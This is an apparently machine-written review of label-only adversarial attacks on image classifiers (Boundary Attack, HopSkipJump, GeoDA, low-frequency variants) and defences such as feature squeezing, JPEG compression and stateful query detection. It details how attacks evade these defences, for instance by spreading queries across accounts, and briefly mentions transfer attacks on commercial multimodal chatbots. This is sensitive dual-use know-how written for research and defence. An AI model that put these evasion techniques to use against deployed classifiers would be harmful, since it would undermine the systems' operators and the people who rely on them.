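# Defences against query-based decision attacks on image classifiers, and how attacks evade them

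## How label-only attacks work and what a defender can observe

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes a picture as a grid of numbers and returns a label, such as "tiger cat". An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier returns a wrong label. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) give the example of VGG-19, a well-known network that might recognise a tiger cat perfectly but label the same picture a bus after small changes to the pixels. They worry most about systems that act on the label, such as cars that read street signs.

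How hard it is to make an adversarial image depends on what the attacker can see. With white-box access, the attacker has the whole model and can compute its gradient, the direction in which a change to the pixels alters the output fastest. In a score-based attack, the attacker can only submit images, but gets back a probability for every class. If a small change lowers the probability of "tiger cat" from 0.93 to 0.91, the attacker keeps it. In a decision-based (or hard-label) attack, the attacker gets back only the label. If the label is "tiger cat" both before and after the change, the attacker learns almost nothing.

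Many real systems return only a label. *QEBA* (Li, Xu and colleagues) gives the example of phones that unlock by face recognition. The developer may receive a confidence score from the company that supplies the software, but the person holding the phone learns only whether it unlocked. An attacker can also train a substitute model and try examples that fool it on the real one, but this requires suitable training data, and there are fairly good defences against it.

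*GuidedRay* (2026), a decision-based attack, describes the usual form of the task. The attacker starts with a picture that the classifier labels correctly, a limit on how much they can change it, and a query budget, which is the maximum number of pictures they can submit to the classifier. The attack succeeds if it produces a wrong label within both limits. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, whereas a targeted attack needs a specific one and usually takes many more queries.

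The commonest measure of the change is its l2 size, the square root of the summed squared differences between the original x and the altered picture x′:

$$\|x'-x\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i (x'_i-x_i)^2}$$

Most experiments use ImageNet, a public collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. At the usual resolution of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, a photograph consists of 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1. A change with an l2 size of 2.3, spread evenly, shifts each number by about 1.5 on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. Some studies instead limit the largest change to any single number (the l∞ size). A limit of 0.05 allows every number to shift by almost 13 on the same scale, which can add up to an l2 size of 19.

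### From a random walk to an estimated direction

Brendel and colleagues built the Boundary Attack, the first decision-based attack that worked on large networks and natural photographs. It starts from a picture that the classifier already assigns to a wrong class, such as random noise for an untargeted attack or a photograph of the wanted class for a targeted one. The attacker then moves this picture towards the original while keeping it misclassified. Each move combines a random sideways shift, which keeps the distance to the original constant, with a small shift towards the original. The attacker keeps the new picture if its label is still wrong, and otherwise discards it and draws another.

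The walk soon reaches the decision boundary, the set of images at which the label changes, and then follows it. Close up, the boundary is nearly flat, so about half of the sideways shifts should stay on the mislabelled side. The attacker shortens the shifts when far fewer than half do. The attack has converged once the forward steps have shrunk to nothing. Its perturbations were about as small as those from white-box attacks, but on ResNet-50, a widely used network, it took 1.2 million queries per image. Far fewer queries were enough to produce changes that people could hardly see.

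HopSkipJump, the method in *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019), uses the pictures that the Boundary Attack discards. It also starts from a mislabelled picture, but finds the boundary by binary search. The attacker submits an equal blend of the mislabelled picture and the original. If the blend is mislabelled, the boundary lies between the blend and the original. Otherwise, it lies between the blend and the mislabelled picture. The attacker then repeats the test on the half that contains the boundary. Ten halvings narrow the search range to about a thousandth of its original length.

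At the boundary the attacker submits a batch of pictures, about 100 in the first round and more in later ones. Each differs from the boundary picture by a tiny shift in a random direction u. Some come back with a wrong label and some with the right one, and the attacker takes the average

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\phi_b\,u_b ,$$

where B is the number of pictures in the batch and φ is +1 for a wrong label and −1 for the right one. Directions that lead into the mislabelled region count in favour, the others count against, and the average points roughly straight across the boundary. Chen and colleagues prove that its expected direction approaches the true gradient as the shifts shrink. The attacker then steps along ĝ, deeper into the mislabelled region, halving the step if the label turns out right, and runs a new binary search back towards the original. The new crossing point usually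 lies closer to the original than the last one did. Then the round begins again.

Each label carries very little information, so the attacker uses most of the queries to estimate the direction. Li, Xu and colleagues calculate that an estimate from 100 labels in 150,528 dimensions has a cosine similarity of only about 0.02 with the true direction, where 1 would be perfect and 0 useless. The attack still works because the attacker repeats the round many times and each binary search brings the picture back to the boundary.

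To save queries, *GeoDA* (Rahmati et al., 2020) treats the decision boundary near the picture as flat. It estimates the line perpendicular to the boundary from the labels of nearby pictures, then searches along that line outwards from the original. It uses few queries in the early rounds, when a rough estimate is enough, and more in the later ones.

QEBA uses the same rounds as HopSkipJump but draws the random shifts from a much smaller set of directions, such as only smooth patterns. If that set still contains a good part of the true gradient, the same number of queries gives a better estimate of it.

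Rahmati and colleagues compared several attacks against ResNet-50 on 350 ImageNet photographs. The table gives the median l2 size of each untargeted attack's perturbations after a given number of queries.

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 47.92 | 24.67 | 5.13 |
| HopSkipJump | 14.56 | 4.01 | 1.85 |
| GeoDA, all directions | 11.76 | 3.35 | 1.06 |
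| GeoDA, smooth patterns only | 8.16 | 2.51 | 1.01 |

Chen and colleagues had measured smaller values for HopSkipJump (9.75, 2.30 and 0.84) on their own set of 100 photographs, so such figures are comparable only within one study. Their median for targeted attacks was still 10.95 after 20,000 queries.

### Query counts in 2025 and 2026

Newer attacks need far fewer queries, at least for the easier task of producing any wrong label within an l∞ limit. *ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) drops the exact binary search. To compare two directions, the attacker only needs a distance at which one gives a wrong label and the other does not, which takes about four queries to find. On six ImageNet networks, with an l∞ limit of 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries, the better version of the attack averaged between 198 and 686 queries and succeeded on at least 99.5% of images.

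*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents DPAttack, which starts from a direction based on the image's frequency content. Under the same l∞ limit on ResNet-50, it succeeded on 55% of images within 50 queries, 66% within 100 and 97.5% within 1,000. Against four commercial image-labelling services, it succeeded on 75% to 100% of images, and successful attacks averaged about 20 queries. FastDrop, which removes frequency bands from the image, needs about 13 queries.

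Part of this drop comes from the looser limit, since an l∞ size of 0.05 allows an l2 size several times larger than HopSkipJump reached after 5,000 queries. The margins over older attacks also call for some caution. Wang and colleagues report that HopSkipJump succeeded on only 12.7% of pictures on ResNet-50 within 10,000 queries, but Chen and colleagues measured a median l∞ size of 0.017 after 5,000 queries on the same type of network, which puts well over half of the pictures inside the limit. Wang and colleagues may have used the version of HopSkipJump that minimises l2 size. This discrepancy does not affect the low counts for the new attacks.

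Small l2 perturbations and targeted attacks still require many queries. Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, report their main results at 5,000 queries. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) states that decision-based attacks need "often up to tens of thousands" of highly similar queries.

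### The trail that an attack leaves

The queries are similar because the attacker has to search in a narrow region around the decision boundary. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) explains that the label changes only when a picture crosses that boundary. Anywhere else, every query returns the same label and the attacker learns nothing. In a binary search, each step changes the picture half as much as the step before. In a HopSkipJump batch, every picture is the same boundary picture with different faint noise added. Rahmati and colleagues counted 17 rounds in a run of 5,000 queries, or nearly 300 pictures per round, most of them clustered around a single point. The clusters also get closer together as the attack proceeds, because the attacker wants to end up close to the original picture.

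The operator of the classifier receives all these pictures in order, along with the account and network address that each came from. The operator does not know the attacker's original picture or size limit, and so cannot tell a finished adversarial example from a step on the way to one. But ordinary users rarely submit hundreds of near-copies of one photograph. In 2019, Chen and colleagues suggested that a service might treat many similar queries in a short time as fraud, and noted that every decision-based attack then known depended on queries near the boundary.

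Limiting the query rate alone is much less effective. Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute at the time. At that rate, the Boundary Attack's 1.2 million queries would take about eleven hours, but 5,000 queries would take less than three minutes, and 20 would not stand out.

### Frequency content

Several of the attacks above favour smooth patterns, and many defences work by removing fine detail. Both rely on describing an image as a sum of waves. Slow, low-frequency waves make up smooth areas and broad shapes, while fast, high-frequency waves make up edges, texture and grain.

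A row of four pixels can illustrate the Fourier transform. The brightness values 7, 3, 3, 3 form a bright dot followed by a dark stretch. The transform splits this row into an average of 4, a slow wave (+2, 0, −2, 0) and a fast wave (+1, −1, +1, −1), which add up pixel by pixel to the original row. A wave's amplitude is its height, here 2 for the slow wave and 1 for the fast one, and its phase is the position of its crests. If the dot moves one pixel to the right, to 3, 7, 3, 3, only the phases change. Amplitude describes how much of each wave the picture contains, while phase determines where the waves line up to form the dot. Deleting the fast wave from the first row leaves 6, 4, 2, 4, a blurred version of the same dot.

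The discrete cosine transform is similar but uses cosine waves in fixed positions. For a row of N pixels, wave number j has the value cos(π(i + ½)j/N) at pixel i, counting both from zero, up to a constant factor. Each wave has one positive or negative number and no separate phase. The row 7, 3, 3, 3 becomes roughly 8.0, 2.6, 2.0 and 1.1, from the slowest wave to the fastest. The squares of these numbers add up to 76, as do the squares of the pixel values. The two sums are equal for every picture, so a perturbation has the same l2 size whether measured in pixels or in waves. An attacker with a fixed l2 limit can therefore make a change of the same size using only low frequencies or only high ones.

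People do not see the two kinds of change equally well. The eye responds most strongly to medium-coarse patterns and progressively less to finer ones. Busy textures also hide changes, so grain that is invisible in a lawn can be obvious in a clear sky. A classifier works directly on pixel values, and training strengthens its response to any pattern that helps predict the label, whether or not a person could see it.

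Classifiers use fine detail (high frequencies) but rely more on coarse structure (low frequencies). Liu and colleagues added noise to 1,000 ImageNet pictures, one frequency at a time, and measured how much the classifier's error rose. On three different networks, the effect declined from low frequencies to high ones, with many ups and downs.

That seems to conflict with Khine and colleagues' complaint that attacks on raw pixels leave visible high-frequency artefacts and mainly exploit brittle fine-detail features. The large number of high-frequency waves may explain much of the difference. If "low" means the lowest quarter of the waves in each direction, low-frequency waves make up only a sixteenth of all the waves in a picture. Random pixel noise spreads evenly over the waves, so fifteen-sixteenths of it falls on higher frequencies, where the classifier is less sensitive. An attacker who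 samples only low frequencies wastes less of the perturbation. Sampling this way cut the l2 size of GeoDA's perturbations by about 27%. In a test of QEBA with 50 pairs of ImageNet pictures and a fixed limit on the mean squared change, it raised the success rate of targeted attacks after 10,000 queries to 76%, from 50% with HopSkipJump. A defence that strips out fine detail should therefore remove much of the noise from an ordinary pixel search but leave a low-frequency perturbation mostly in place.

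### Stateless and stateful defences

A stateless defence treats each image on its own. The operator might reduce the number of colours, compress the image or add random noise before classifying it, to try to remove the perturbation. The main measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacked images that end up with a wrong label within the attack's limits on queries and perturbation size, so a success rate means little without those limits.

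Accuracy under attack equals the original accuracy times one minus the attack's success rate. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, HopSkipJump succeeded on 11.0% of handwritten digits against a network trained to resist such attacks, which left an accuracy of 87.58%. Defending by blurring or compressing images can also lower accuracy on harmless pictures, because it can destroy detail that the classifier needs, so a fair report includes accuracy without any attack.

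A stateful defence records past queries and compares new ones with them. Storing and comparing whole images would be slow, so some systems, such as Blacklight (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020), keep only a fingerprint of each image. This is a short set of hash values (numbers computed from the image) that is nearly the same for near-copies. Li, Shan and colleagues measure success by detection rate, the share of attacks flagged before they are complete, and detection coverage, the share of one attack's queries that are flagged.

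A system can detect an attack while flagging very few of its queries. If an attack takes 1,000 queries and the system flags only the 900th, the attack counts as detected, but coverage, the share of its queries that are flagged, is 0.1%. An attacker with a second account can carry on from the 901st query. When coverage is high, an operator who rejects every flagged query leaves such an attacker with hardly any labels to work from.

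The false positive rate is the share of harmless queries that the system wrongly flags. On a service that receives a million harmless queries a day, a rate of 0.1% means a thousand wrongly flagged images daily. An operator can catch more attacks by lowering the similarity needed for a flag, but this also flags more harmless queries, so a detection rate is nearly meaningless without the matching false positive rate.

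### Why the attacker in the test must know the defence

An existing attack may fail against a new defence simply because it wasn't designed with that defence in mind. An adaptive attack is. The standard cautionary example is defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the output probabilities of a first. In early tests, as Brendel and colleagues recount, it cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%. Later work showed that it had only flattened the gradients those attacks relied on. When attackers computed gradients one step earlier in the network, the success rate returned to almost 100%. The Boundary Attack, which uses no gradients, needed perturbations of about the same size with and without the defence on handwritten digits, and only moderately larger ones with the defence on small colour photographs.

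Randomness can mislead an evaluator in a similar way. Region-based classification classifies random points around the submitted image and returns the majority label. Near the boundary, that label can change from one query to the next, and Chen and colleagues found that this made HopSkipJump's binary search unstable. An evaluator who stopped there might have reported a strong defence. When Chen and colleagues made the search less exact, the attack succeeded with 2,000 queries per image on 82% of handwritten digits under their l∞ limit and 93% under their l2 limit.

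To evade a stateful defence, an adaptive attacker must make successive queries look unrelated while still learning from their labels. Li, Shan and colleagues therefore test their detector first on attackers who are unaware of it and then on attackers who design countermeasures. They assume throughout that a banned attacker returns under another account.

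## Feature squeezing: reducing colour depth and smoothing

An ordinary digital photograph stores each colour value as one of 256 levels, far more than a person needs to recognise its contents. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) argued that this extra precision mainly gives attackers more ways to alter an image. Their defence removes some of it before the image reaches the classifier, either by rounding the colour values or by smoothing neighbouring pixels.

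To round a value v between 0 and 1 to i bits, the operator computes

$$v'=\frac{\mathrm{round}\big((2^i-1)\,v\big)}{2^i-1}.$$

Reducing each colour channel to four bits leaves 16 levels, spaced 17 apart on the 0-to-255 scale. Values of 130 and 133 both round to 136, so an attacker's change of 3 disappears. But a change from 126 to 129 grows from 3 to 17, because the cutoff between two levels is at 127.5, so 126 rounds to 119 and 129 rounds to 136.

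In a photograph whose values are spread evenly, a change of 3 crosses a cutoff 3 times in 17. Each crossing changes the rounded value by 17, so the average change is still 3, but the l2 size rises by a factor of about 2.4. Rounding therefore turns a faint pattern across all the pixels into scattered jumps, and a perturbation that only just changed the label may no longer change it. Handwritten digits are much easier to defend, since nearly every pixel is close to black or white. With 1-bit rounding and a cutoff of 0.5, adding 0.30 to a pixel below 0.20 has no effect.

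The median filter replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it. Suppose a two-by-two window holds 120, 121, 122 and a 255 set by the attacker. The middle two values are 121 and 122, and Xu and colleagues take the larger, so the filter outputs 122. Rounding would have left the 255 unchanged. The filter does not remove smooth changes. If the attacker raises all four values by 3, the median also rises by 3. For colour photographs, Xu and colleagues also tried non-local means, which averages similar-looking patches from different parts of the picture.

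### Classifying the squeezed picture, or comparing it with the original

The simplest way to use feature squeezing is to classify the squeezed picture and return that label. Xu and colleagues tested this on MNIST (grey handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels), CIFAR-10 (colour photographs in ten classes, 32 by 32 pixels) and ImageNet. They used up to eleven white-box attacks, none of them adapted to the defence. The table gives the share of pictures that the classifier labelled correctly.

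| Dataset | Squeezing | Harmless pictures | Attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | none | 99.43% | 13.00% |
| MNIST | 1 bit | 99.33% | 62.70% |
| MNIST | 2×2 median | 99.28% | 48.10% |
| CIFAR-10 | none | 94.84% | 2.27% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 bits | 93.11% | 44.82% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2×2 median | 89.29% | 77.27% |
| ImageNet | none | 69.70% | 2.78% |
| ImageNet | 4 bits | 68.00% | 52.11% |
| ImageNet | 2×2 median | 65.40% | 68.11% |

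The averages combine very different results for different attacks. On ImageNet, 4-bit rounding brought accuracy to more than 80% against Carlini and Wagner's l2 attack, which looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. Against the fast gradient sign method, a cruder attack that makes larger changes, accuracy reached only 5%.

Xu and colleagues advise against this use on its own. If the operator rounds to 1 bit, an attacker can submit a picture whose pixel values are all 0.49 or 0.51. A person sees plain grey, but rounding turns it into whatever black-and-white image the attacker chose. Their follow-up, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), repeats the warning and recommends squeezing mainly for detection.

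The detector classifies both versions and compares the two lists of class probabilities, g(x) for the original and g(x_sq) for the squeezed picture:

$$\text{score}=\|g(x)-g(x_{sq})\|_1 .$$

This L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences and runs from 0 to 2. If the classifier gives the original 0.9 for bus and 0.1 for tiger cat, and the squeezed version 0.2 for bus and 0.8 for tiger cat, the score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. With several squeezers, the operator takes the largest score, because each squeezer undoes a different kind of perturbation. The system rejects the picture if that score exceeds a threshold, which Xu and colleagues chose so that at most 5% of the harmless pictures in a training set exceeded it. The threshold was 0.0029 for MNIST, 1.14 for CIFAR-10 and 1.21 for ImageNet. It is much lower for MNIST because squeezing hardly affects predictions on digits but can greatly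 change predictions on unaltered photographs.

The best combinations detected 98.15% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST, 84.53% on CIFAR-10 and 85.94% on ImageNet. The false positive rates on new pictures were 3.98%, 4.93% and 8.33%, respectively. Detection was worst for the fast gradient sign method, at 21% on CIFAR-10 and 43% on ImageNet.

### Attackers who know the network

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked the squeezers with full knowledge of the network and the defence. Rounding gives an attacker no useful gradient, because a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value unchanged. They therefore computed gradients as if the rounding were absent, checked after each step whether the network mislabelled the rounded picture, and restarted from several random points. They built the median filter into the network and computed gradients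 through it.

The attacks found an adversarial example for practically every picture, with a success rate of 100% against each defence in the table below. The numbers in the table are the average l2 sizes of the perturbations.

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Rounding (1 bit; 3 bits for CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Median filter (3×3; 2×2 for CIFAR-10) | 1.29 | 0.205 |
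| Detector combining both | 4.76 | 0.601 |

The median filter gave no protection. Rounding forced larger changes, but the CIFAR-10 figure of 0.945 is probably too high. Passing the combined detector took a change of only 0.601, even though a picture must get nearly the same wrong prediction with and without rounding. The search against rounding alone must therefore have missed smaller solutions. The CIFAR-10 pictures that fooled the detector had an average score of 0.168, lower than the originals' 0.225.

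Xu and colleagues ran the same attack on their own MNIST detector and got lower success rates of 68% for untargeted attacks and 44% or 24% for targeted ones, depending on the target. They attributed the difference to a better network and a much stricter threshold (0.0029, compared with the 0.3076 that He and colleagues had used from an earlier version). They also objected that the attack did not limit the size of its changes and often produced unrecognisable digits. When they capped the change to any pixel at 0.3, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time.

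The objection is fair for digits, where an l2 size of 4.76 over 784 pixels amounts to about 43 brightness levels per pixel, which is hard to call small. But on CIFAR-10, 0.601 amounts to fewer than 3 levels per value, and Xu and colleagues ran no adaptive test there. The strongest evidence for the detector therefore comes from digits, the dataset that suits it best.

Drawing the 1-bit cutoff at random around 0.5 reduced the untargeted success rate on MNIST from 68% to 17%. An attacker who prepared for three cutoffs at once raised it to 46.5%, with even larger perturbations.

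An attacker may be able to evade the detector without knowing about it. In *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, Sharma and Chen (2018) strengthened existing attacks by requiring the wrong class to win by a wider margin. At the strength that Xu and colleagues had tested, untargeted Carlini-Wagner attacks got past the detector on 0% of MNIST pictures and 32% of CIFAR-10 pictures. At the highest strength, these rates rose to 87% and 100%. A picture misclassified by a wide margin keeps its wrong label after squeezing, so the predictions before and after squeezing agree and the detector's score stays low. The stronger attacks needed larger perturbations. On CIFAR-10, the average l2 size rose from 0.27 to 1.42 for a success rate of 96%, and to 2.83 for 100%.

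### What changes when the attacker sees only labels

A label-only attacker must rely on the labels the classifier gives to rounded images. If a digit image is rounded to 1 bit per pixel, the faint noise in a HopSkipJump batch may not push any pixel across the rounding cutoff. The classifier then receives the same image every time, so the labels give the attacker no information. The last steps of a binary search fail for the same reason.

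An attacker learns more from photographs. Shifting every value by 1 moves about one value in 17 across a 4-bit cutoff, or nearly 9,000 of the 150,528 values in an ImageNet picture. The label can still change, but the attacker learns only about the values near a cutoff. A shift of 17 always moves a value to a new level, so an attacker can take bigger steps and accept a coarser search. FastDrop, which deletes whole frequency bands, makes coarse changes from the start.

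Published tests disagree about how much squeezing helps, largely because they set the attacker different tasks. In *From Attack to Defense*, Juraev, Abuhamad and colleagues (2024) applied 4-bit rounding and a 2×2 median filter to finished attack images. The Boundary Attack was ineffective against every defence tested on ImageNet, CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10. Squeezing also reduced HopSkipJump's success, though rounding was the weakest of the defences. In one example, HopSkipJump made a network label an airship as a sea cucumber with 63% confidence. Rounding restored the label "airship" with 68% confidence, and the median filter restored it with nearly 100%.

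Juraev and colleagues explain that these attacks stop as soon as they cross the decision boundary, so a slight disturbance pushes the image back across it. That is plausible for HopSkipJump, but it can't be the full explanation, because they say the same of SimBA, a score-based attack that no defence did much against.

A real attacker would query the defended classifier, so every label would already include the effect of squeezing. The attacker would continue until the classifier mislabelled the squeezed image. Squeezing could make the search slower or the perturbation larger, but it could not restore the correct label once the attack had succeeded.

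Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, come closer to this situation. They criticise an earlier benchmark for using examples made against undefended models, and they ran the Boundary Attack and a second label-only attack against an ImageNet classifier with reduced bit depth. Rounding made the network more robust than it was undefended, but defences that randomise the input did better in most cases. Rounding also cut accuracy on clean images from 78.0% to 61.8%, a much larger drop than the 1.7 points Xu and colleagues found on a different network. Dong and colleagues used the attacks' default settings, so an attack with step sizes chosen to suit the rounding might have done better.

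Evolutionary search, which mutates images and keeps the best ones, also works well against rounding. *An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances* (2022) reports success rates of 99.5% and 100% against 3-bit rounding. Squeezing has since served as a baseline for newer defences. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026), for example, compares a defence modelled on the retina with 3-bit rounding.

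The operator can use the detector even if the attacker never sees the probabilities it compares. In *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), at a false positive rate of about 5%, the detector flagged 99.98% of HopSkipJump's images on MNIST, 94.42% on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), 84.16% on CIFAR-10 and 48.92% on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

Part of the decline may come from the score itself. If a picture lies exactly on the boundary between two classes, with a probability of 0.5 for each, and squeezing restores the right class with complete certainty, the score is only 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0. This is below the thresholds that Xu and colleagues needed for photographs. The classifier's uncertainty makes the picture suspicious, but the L1 distance alone would not flag it. This cannot be the usual outcome on CIFAR-10, where the detector still caught most of the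 pictures, but it shows that an attack can stay below the threshold by stopping near the boundary as well as by moving far into the wrong class.

A label-only attack is also easier to detect because it sends many queries, and the detector can test each one. Xu and colleagues found that their detector flagged 22% of failed adversarial examples on CIFAR-10, compared with 5% of harmless pictures. If the same rate held for the queries of a label-only search, 1,000 of them would raise about 220 flags, against about 50 for 1,000 ordinary queries. An operator who counted flags per account could tell the attacker from an ordinary user, at least until the attacker spread the queries over several accounts.

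## JPEG compression and attacks confined to low frequencies

JPEG compression also works by rounding, but it rounds the strengths of the waves that make up a picture, not its pixel values. An operator who uses it as a defence compresses each submitted image, decompresses it and classifies the result. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy, 2016) tested this, noting that virtually every image classification dataset consists of JPEG files. Compression often restored much of the accuracy lost to small perturbations made with the fast gradient sign method, but it was not enough against larger ones. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) attributes the benefit mainly to the loss of high frequencies.

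JPEG soon failed against attackers with white-box access. According to *Keep It Real* (2025), a study of compression as a defence, Shin and Song bypassed it entirely by building a version of JPEG through which they could compute gradients. A label-only attacker cannot compute gradients, so JPEG might still have worked against decision-based attacks.

### How JPEG rounds waves

The encoder first converts red, green and blue into one brightness channel and two colour channels. It cuts each channel into blocks of 8×8 pixels and applies the discrete cosine transform to every block. This gives 64 coefficients per block, one for the average and 63 for waves of different fineness. The encoder divides each coefficient F by a number Q from a quantisation table and rounds the result. The decoder multiplies by Q again, so the coefficient comes back as

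$$F'=Q\cdot\mathrm{round}(F/Q).$$

Q is therefore the step between the values that a coefficient can take. In the standard's brightness table, the steps range from 10 for a slow wave to 121 for a fine one. In the colour table, 51 of the 64 steps are 99. Both tables are based on what viewers can see and are only examples, so an encoder may use others (ISO/IEC, 1993).

Suppose that two brightness coefficients are zero in the original picture. The attacker adds 12 to the slowest horizontal wave, where the step is 11. Since 12/11 is 1.09, it rounds to 1, and the decoder returns 11, so the change survives almost intact. The attacker also adds 30 to the finest diagonal wave, where the step is 99. Since 30/99 is 0.30, it rounds to 0, and the change disappears. Before compression, the first change shifts the pixels in the block by a root mean square of 1.5 brightness levels and the second by 3.75,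 so JPEG removes the larger change and keeps the smaller.

The result also depends on the starting value. If the fine wave's coefficient had started at 40, adding 30 would have taken it past the cutoff at 49.5, and the decoder would have returned 99 instead of 0. Coarse steps can therefore magnify a change, as they do in feature squeezing. This happens less often with JPEG because most fine waves in a photograph have coefficients close to zero, well away from any cutoff, while pixel values are spread over the whole brightness range, so some always lie near a cutoff. JPEG can therefore erase faint grain that colour rounding would turn into scattered jumps.

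These steps apply at a quality setting of 50. For other settings, Wuffs (2025), an open-source image library, follows the formula of libjpeg, a widely used JPEG program. The encoder multiplies every step by s/100, with

$$s=\begin{cases}5000/\text{quality} & \text{if quality}<50\\ 200-2\cdot\text{quality} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

At quality 75, libjpeg's default, s is 50, and the steps of 11 and 99 shrink to 6 and 50. JPEG preserves the change of 12 exactly. The change of 30 now survives too, but it grows to 50 because 30/50 rounds to 1. At quality 20, the steps are 28 and 248, and JPEG erases both changes. An operator could choose such a low setting, but it would also remove much more detail from harmless pictures.

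### Why smooth perturbations survive

Suppose an attacker adds random noise that shifts each pixel by about 3 brightness levels. The cosine transform preserves the l2 norm, so each of the 64 coefficients in a block also changes by about 3. At quality 50, JPEG rounds a coefficient that starts at zero back to zero unless it changes by at least 5, and for most frequencies the threshold is far higher. This rounding removes nearly all the noise at higher frequencies.

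A smooth perturbation of the same l2 size changes fewer coefficients by larger amounts. The total change in each block is still 24 (the square root of 64, times 3), but most of it is in the block's average and its three slowest waves. If it were spread evenly over these four coefficients, each would change by 12 (24 divided by the square root of 4). Their quantization steps are 16, 11, 12 and 12, so most of the perturbation would survive compression.

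Because JPEG's quantisation steps reflect what people can see, compression tends to erase changes that a viewer would miss and keep those that a viewer might notice. An attacker who uses the lowest frequencies may therefore get past JPEG with a change that is small in l2 size but more visible. *Adversarial Attacks and Defense based on JPEG Coefficients*, a master's thesis, compares success rates with perceived distance. Changes to medium frequencies worked best on that measure, and their advantage was especially clear when JPEG was the defence.

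Smooth perturbations also work well in attacks that send no queries. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) describes an attack that prepares images on substitute models, steering the perturbation towards lower frequencies, and then submits them to commercial chatbots that accept pictures. After JPEG compression at quality 75, its success rate against Anthropic's Claude was 9.3 points higher than the strongest earlier attack's. After cropping and enlarging, the lead was 16.0 points. Cropping is not a frequency filter, so smooth perturbations probably have advantages besides surviving compression. They also change less when the picture shifts by a few pixels.

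### The low-frequency Boundary Attack

Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, adapted the Boundary Attack to search only smooth changes. The original attack draws its random sideways shift independently for every pixel. The adapted version draws random amplitudes only for the lowest-frequency cosine waves across the whole picture, sets the others to zero and converts the result into pixels, separately for each colour channel. If it keeps the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction, a 224 × 224 picture needs 28 × 28 = 784 random numbers per channel, or 2,352 in total, which is 1.6% of the original 150,528.

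The highest-frequency wave of these repeats about every 16 pixels, so only half a cycle fits across an 8-pixel JPEG block. The slowest waves in JPEG's transform have the same frequency, and their steps in the quantization table are among the smallest.

To test whether a classifier is more sensitive to low-frequency noise, Guo and colleagues first added random noise of various sizes to 1,000 ImageNet pictures and classified the results with ResNet-50. Noise from the lowest eighth of the frequencies changed the label most often, and noise from the full range least often. The smaller number of dimensions does not fully explain this, because Sharma, Ding and Brubaker found, as Guo and colleagues note, that perturbing only the high frequencies does not give the same benefit.

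A restricted search could miss the best solutions, so Guo and colleagues also ran Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack within each range. The l2 sizes in the table follow from the average mean squared change they report.

| Waves kept in each direction | Numbers to search | Success rate | l2 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 150,528 | 100% | 2.0 |
| Lowest 1/8 | 2,352 | 100% | 3.2 |
| Lowest 1/16 | 588 | 95.5% | 4.9 |
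| Lowest 1/32 | 147 | 56.0% | 4.8 |

An attacker who has gradients does better using all the frequencies, because restricting the attack to the lowest eighth makes the perturbation about 1.6 times as large. The advantage of low frequencies is that a random search finds a usable perturbation there sooner.

In label-only tests on 1,000 pictures, Guo and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the mean squared change fell below 0.001, which corresponds to an l2 size of 12.27, or about 8 brightness levels per pixel value. Successful low-frequency attacks took a median of 1,128 queries, compared with 4,020 for the original Boundary Attack. To reach an average l2 size of 6.98, the low-frequency attack needed 2,926 queries on average and the original needed 14,217.

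Only part of this saving comes from the choice of frequencies. The original attack sends two queries per round, one after the sideways shift and one after the step towards the original picture. The new version keeps the size of the sideways shift fixed and needs only one. The gap is much smaller when counted in rounds, with medians of about 2,010 for the original attack and 1,128 for the new one. However, the new attack also uses some of its queries to find the best frequency range for each picture, by trying several ranges in parallel and repeatedly dropping the less successful half.

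### Results against JPEG and colour rounding

Guo and colleagues then preprocessed the classifier's inputs with either JPEG compression at quality 75 or rounding to 3 bits per colour channel, and ran both attacks against each defence. The original Boundary Attack made no progress against either. The low-frequency version reduced the average mean squared change to about 0.001 after 30,000 queries in both cases, although it still failed on some pictures. The attacker did not need to know which defence the operator was using.

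The defences did slow the attack. Without them, half of the successful attacks reached a change of 0.001 within 1,128 queries. With them, the average change over all pictures took about 30,000 queries to fall to that level. A median and an average are not strictly comparable, especially over different sets of pictures, but the difference is far too large for that to explain. An operator who uses JPEG and also watches for similar queries therefore has many more of them to examine.

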